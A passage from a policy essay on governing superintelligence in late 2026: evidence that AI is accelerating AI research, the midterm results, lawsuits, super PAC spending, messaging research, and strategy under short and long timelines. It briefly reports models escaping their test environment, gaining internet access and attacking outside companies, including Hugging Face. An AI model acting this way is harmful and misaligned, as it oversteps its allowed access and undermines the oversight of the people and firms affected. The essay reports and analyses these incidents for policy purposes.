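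Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that a doubling implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, so methods must have been improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up,

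speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

which gives a range of 4 to 9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, raises this to about 10 because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. The result is sensitive to the starting estimate, however. By the same reasoning, an overall acceleration of 1.4 times would need a labour speed-up of only about 3, before allowing for harder discoveries.

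Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

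Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The companies may really differ, or DeepMind's view may have changed within weeks.

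Forecasts vary accordingly. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration simply continued, it would produce superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend a short trend, which harder problems could slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, and reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks many less worried people also expect very capable AI within five or ten years, but expect it to change the physical world slowly.

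The public also learns about this late, so voters can't respond to decisions while companies are making them. METR published its estimate about a year after the acceleration began, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

### The vote of November 2026

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Polls suggest that anxiety about AI contributed at most indirectly, although The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that 1 percent of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest figure for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). AI may still have mattered through other issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin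 and Ford, 2026) argues that it fed worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption.

Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but the Democrats' central campaign material focused on tax breaks for data centre developers.

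Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In areas that passed restrictions, the vote was much the same whichever party the area favoured. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centres.

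These votes could slow AI even though few people cast them for that reason. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. But developers could move to countries with weaker oversight, which would make the world's computing capacity harder to monitor.

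### Laws, a lawsuit and two pauses

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to pass tests and win approval. It would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028. The election disrupted Republican plans to override state AI laws, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Democrats win Congress*.

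The votes to pass a bill may still be hard to find. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that very different kinds of Democrats won. Investigations need fewer votes, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

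Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders. A judge could grant their request without a change in public opinion. But using business-practice laws to stop a whole line of research is unlikely to work. Two days before the suit, Persily had said that existing liability law was inadequate for an existential risk.

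The companies have acted fastest. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection. The second pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

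| Event | Main cause | Part played by fear of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against data centres | Electricity bills, water and the local environment | Small |
| Democratic victory | The economy, corruption and discontent with the government | Very small |
| Expected federal law | Democratic majorities and broad support for AI rules | Probably large in the demand for tests and approval, small in the votes behind it |
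| Lawsuit | Campaigners' fear of catastrophe | Central |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unexpected access to the internet | Central, but among staff and executives |

Worries about jobs and household bills have influenced far more votes than fear of superintelligence has. That fear has had its effect mainly through company staff, campaigners and a few legislators.

### If superintelligence is three years away

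In this scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2029, and Americans would vote in only one more federal election before then, in November 2028. Under Todd's extrapolation, AI systems would be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The only Congress that could set rules before that happens meets in January 2027, and voters have already chosen it. They can still write to its members, give money to their opponents and threaten to vote them out.

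Most people already say they are concerned, so nobody would need to persuade the majority that the danger is real. AI would not have to become most voters' top issue either, because a few percent who would change sides over it could be enough to frighten legislators in close districts. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favour AI safety, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". The German Greens helped make solar power cheap with less than 7 percent of the vote.

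Voters would have to make demands about what companies do inside their laboratories. Rules on chatbots for children, for example, would not affect the handover of research to AI. Companies would also have to disclose much more about their unreleased models, or voters would be reacting to systems that were months out of date.

A brief burst of public concern could be enough if Congress had a bill ready, because the agencies that such a law creates usually survive after interest fades. A law passed in early 2027 would come about four years after a majority became concerned. That is close to the three years the ban on CFC sprays took, but CFCs had cheap substitutes and AI does not. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. A treaty on this schedule would probably require an incident as alarming as the ozone hole while people could still control the systems involved.

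### If superintelligence is fifteen years away

Fifteen years would include seven more federal elections, four of them presidential. That would be enough time to establish effective rules, but it would not guarantee them. The ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Fifteen years after Hansen's climate testimony, governments had negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States had rejected it.

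Here public concern would have to last and to cross party lines. A brief alarm in 2027 could produce a law that a later Congress weakened once attention had moved on, long before anyone had built the systems it was meant to control. Liberals are already much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and Republicans could later weaken a law that only Democrats supported, as they did with the 2022 climate law.

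If superintelligence does not arrive when some advocates now expect it, advocates could lose credibility, as Sagan did after his failed prediction about Kuwait's oil fires. People who had heard that 2027 or 2028 would be decisive might pay less attention to a better-founded warning in 2038.

Voters would meanwhile encounter AI mainly through their work, their bills and their children's schools. That could keep AI politically important throughout, but it would not necessarily keep voters interested in superintelligence. A government might spend years retraining workers and protecting children and still have no way to stop a company from automating its research.

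Some decisions would have to be made sooner. Weights that a company publishes in 2027 will still be in circulation in 2041, and anyone who has them could run them on much cheaper computers. Smuggled chips are a smaller problem over this period because they will wear out or become obsolete. A government that lost track of them in the 2020s could also keep better records of their replacements.

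## What the comparison implies for AI governance strategy

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether leaders in government and business would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts to make them. He answered "probably not". People who want governments to control superintelligence still disagree about strategy, largely because they answer a similar question differently. If officials will act once they understand the danger, advocates need only brief them; otherwise, somebody has to make officials face consequences for not acting.

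### Would leaders act without pressure?

Muehlhauser first set out a case for hope, crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this argument, visible signs would probably appear before human-level AI, because most technical progress is gradual. Leaders who saw the signs would take precautions, as they had against asteroids, and these would be good enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible signs above 10 percent, thought leaders often failed to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to be too weak. His examples of past failures included climate change, the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis.

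*Elites and AI* collected other people's opinions. Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, was encouraged that governments had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed. He added that AI threatened people already alive, so even leaders with no interest in the far future had a reason to act. Paul Christiano expected developers to face a series of control problems, each only slightly harder than the last, and to have strong commercial reasons to solve them.

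The economist James Miller was more pessimistic. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly lowers the risk of destroying the world, but a country can win by hurrying if its rival goes slowly, and will lose if only its rival hurries. Both may therefore hurry, even if both would rather go slowly together. Anna Salamon, replying to a different pessimist, pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone. That gives rivals a reason to make an agreement, though they might still break it for the reasons Miller described.

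The signs had appeared by September 2026, when models had attacked outside companies and the heads of all the major AI companies were asking for a slowdown and federal legislation. But *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that President Trump blamed the alarm on a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That is close to the reasoning Miller feared. Some Anthropic employees asked whether their company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). They also quote Christiano, who was optimistic in 2013 but now sees about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year and "very little chance" of a smooth transition.

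So far, Muehlhauser's doubts about leaders have proved more justified than his doubts about visible signs. Leaders seem to need outside pressure, but it does not have to come from the general public.

### Persuading officials and experts first

A campaign can reach officials quickly because there are few of them. In December 2024 the campaign group ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians without introductions to offer briefings on extinction risk. By May 2026, 125 of them from several parties had signed its statement calling for binding regulation, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI credits this coalition with two debates in Parliament. Fewer than one in ten members of the two houses have signed, and signing a statement is much less politically risky than voting against one's own party. Still, few campaigns of this size have got as far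 in 16 months.

The older cases offer another reason to start with experts. Cryonicists and Drexler sought publicity early, and scientists in neighbouring fields turned against them. Advocates of AI safety face less risk of a similar backlash now that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies have endorsed their warning.

Some proposals would make officials better informed without involving voters much. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan panel like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) proposes that Congress rebuild its technical advisory office, which closed in 1995.

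An insider strategy is weak because officials can undo its results with little political risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the European Union's AI Act among the insiders' successes. By then, Trump had already rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its act. Few voters would have noticed either change. George W. Bush similarly suffered little political harm for rejecting the Kyoto Protocol.

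Small groups in the earlier cases usually won when a stronger interest wanted the same thing. The L5 Society helped delay the Moon Treaty alongside mining and aerospace companies, then lost its campaign for solar satellites without their support. The strongest ally of AI safety groups is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the pro-regulation group Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In November 2026 critics signed a statement accusing the company of using its safety branding to gather power. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, said that many safety groups privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding. His claim can't be checked, but a group that depends on an AI company's money has an obvious reason not to ask that company to stop.

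### Mobilising the public

Supporters of a mass movement want officials to fear voters as well as lobbyists. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer that a pause was already popular and that his group's job was to turn that support into action. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support and won its first major law after 20 years.

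Studies of protest give the strategy some support. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites Agnone's study of American environmental laws from 1960 to 1998, in which each additional protest covered by the *New York Times* raised the likelihood of a law passing by 1.2 percent. If that is a relative increase, one more protest would raise a 10 percent chance to about 10.1 percent. The fund pays for protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work, and strong public concern may produce both more protests and more laws.

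Some researchers deal with this problem by comparing protests on rainy and dry days, since rain lowers turnout for reasons unrelated to people's politics. Their results mostly favour peaceful protest. But *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, which covers 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, reports that protests caused a lot of online activity but had little effect on attitudes, except for those after the murder of George Floyd. Like cryonics, most of these movements gained attention much more easily than support.

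Disruptive protest does not seem to cause the backlash that many people expect. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a test of British adults' reactions to 100 real news articles, chosen at random but with widely read ones more likely to appear. The Daily Climate's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* summarises a review of 50 studies that also found no general backlash. It also describes a "radical flank effect", in which controversial protesters increase support for moderate groups. However, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab warned that violence can discredit a whole movement, and Transformer reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in 2025 over a threat that an activist had allegedly made.

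The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that AI safety can benefit from a movement at all. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that movements hold on to simple demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now be making an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Leicht also expects more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over a safety movement.

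Leicht adds that organised campaigning could make genuine support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks they did so because opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. He also argues that the radical flank effect helps moderates only when the public can tell them apart from the radicals, which is hard if the same donors fund both.

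The objection about changing demands is weaker against a ban on building superintelligence, which does not depend on a particular model or threshold. Leicht's worry that a movement would be taken over looks better founded after the 2026 votes, when most of the effort went into opposing data centres. But nobody has yet tried a large movement against superintelligence. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington inspired by Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The anti-nuclear march of 1982 drew about a million.

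The climate case makes polarisation the hardest danger to dismiss. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly divisive issue. Since then, American liberals have become much more worried than conservatives about human extinction from AI. The split is not complete, because 17 percent of both Trump and Harris voters told Politico in September that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. A movement that recruited mainly on the left could turn this partial split into a full partisan divide.

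### Starting from jobs and children

A coalition could instead begin with worries that people already have. The best-known evidence for this comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four random messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. In the simplest way of scoring such a test,

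score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank the messages fairly precisely. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest.

The scores only rank messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Choosing a sentence on a screen is also much easier than writing to a legislator. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the whole theme's score, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about children may therefore be more useful to a campaign than the higher-scoring ones about jobs.

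Extinction messages did better once people heard about a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reaction to a script. In the first round, warnings from company heads did not convince conservatives. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The script that worked began with jobs, data centres and children, then covered the attack, future catastrophe and specific rules, in that order.

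Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so it is unclear from the groups how much the incident contributed. But the result is consistent with the history of global warming, where Hansen's warning attracted far more attention during a drought.

A long argument can also change minds, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a discussion of Soares's book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. An audience that starts at 50 percent is not typical of the public, and most voters will never spend an evening on the subject.

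Advocates sometimes claim that talk of extinction has backfired. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for Seismic, wrote with colleagues in November 2025 that such concern was steady at around 60 percent. The apparent fall may well come from comparing answers to different questions.

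The greater risk with a broad coalition is that it wins a law that does not address superintelligence. British officials responded to the nanotechnology scare by studying nanoparticles, which was sensible but would have done nothing about self-copying machines. Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge the new Congress by changes they can feel in their daily lives, which favours rules on household bills and chatbots over rules on research inside AI laboratories. Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow causes, such as protecting children or artists' copyright. He thinks such groups would be harder for other causes to take over and would do less harm to the reputation of existing safety organisations. But the laws they want could also fail to cover the laboratories' research.

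### What campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

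| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| Senate, South Carolina | Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost |

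Each side got little for its money in the race Bores lost. Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one, but its candidate lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who supports AI regulation, but the winner supports it too.

Hashim thinks members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less. That is plausible, but the results don't prove that voters punished it. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so the national swing to the Democrats explains the losses about as well as a backlash against the money does.

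Overall win rates are even less informative. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, boasted of a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

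Brad Carson, the founder of Public First, told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public sentiment than $100 million and 15 percent. But The Argument's poll showed that people who favour AI rules seldom base their vote on them. The industry may have helped Carson with this problem, since its spending made AI a more visible issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

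### Drafting laws before the next alarm

Kingdon's policy windows, the brief periods when a proposal can become law, give small groups a reason to draft laws early. In September 2026, a window opened at a bad time. Eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Later that month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

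By October, congressional Democrats alone had put forward a wide range of competing proposals, as Hashim and Irwin described in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). Advocates could probably achieve more by getting rival sponsors to agree on one bill than by writing another. The revised FRONTIER Act of November is a candidate, since it covers the risk from AI that improves itself and sets minimum federal rules that states could exceed.

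A bill can also go out of date. Leicht points out that thresholds based on computing used in training have already become unworkable. A law should last longer if it gives a regulator powers to use as the technology changes. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommends such powers, including authority to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. In Britain, ControlAI has given the prime minister's office a complete draft bill.

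Someone also has to watch a bill's wording until the final vote, because few voters would notice a change to it, however worried they were about the technology. In 2003, a late change of wording removed the study of Drexler's assemblers from the American nanotechnology bill.

### The case against raising the alarm

Some people think the alarm about AI is itself the problem. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that heavy-handed rules would sacrifice innovation, and hopes the threat of a presidential veto will produce lighter ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, strict limits would delay useful products to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

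Alarm can also do harm if the danger is real. Telling governments that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful gives them a reason to build it first. Drexler drew that conclusion about nanotechnology, and some Anthropic employees reason similarly about their rivals. Fear may also discourage ordinary people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which reminders of death made people defensive, though researchers have struggled to replicate some of the field's main results.

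The harm from a false alarm depends on the remedy. If superintelligence turned out to be harmless or remote, requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would do little harm, whereas a long ban on advanced research could prevent the development of new medicines. Uncertainty about the danger is therefore a better argument against the measures with the greatest downsides than against all measures. People who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more will still think a ban is worth its downsides.

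### What depends on the timeline

| Choice | If superintelligence is about three years away | If it is about fifteen years away |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to persuade first | Officials and company leaders who can act now | Voters and politicians in both parties |
| Use of public pressure | Concentrate it on a bill that already exists | Build organisations that last through periods of low attention |
| Congress's own expertise | Probably too slow to matter | Worth rebuilding |
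| Nearer worries | Useful only if the bill also covers work inside laboratories | Useful for keeping AI on the agenda |

Some people who expect superintelligence very soon have given up on laws and hope to persuade the companies to slow down. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, calls this "a terrible plan", because Congress can move faster than these people assume. Hashim thinks the states are more promising. California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the Newsom report's recommendations in January. But an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

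If superintelligence is fifteen years away, a law needs support from both parties to last that long, so campaigners would have good reason to accept a weaker bill with Republican votes over a stronger one without them. That trade makes less sense if superintelligence is three years away, because any later bill might come too late to matter.

Incident reporting is useful on either schedule because it would give officials evidence and the public the kind of concrete story that persuaded conservatives in the focus groups. Independent funding also matters either way, since advocates may have to oppose the companies that now support them.

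Advocates should also be careful with dates. Christiano's estimate of a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year is frightening, but a campaign that turned it into a prediction for 2027 would, by that estimate, have about a two-thirds chance of being wrong.
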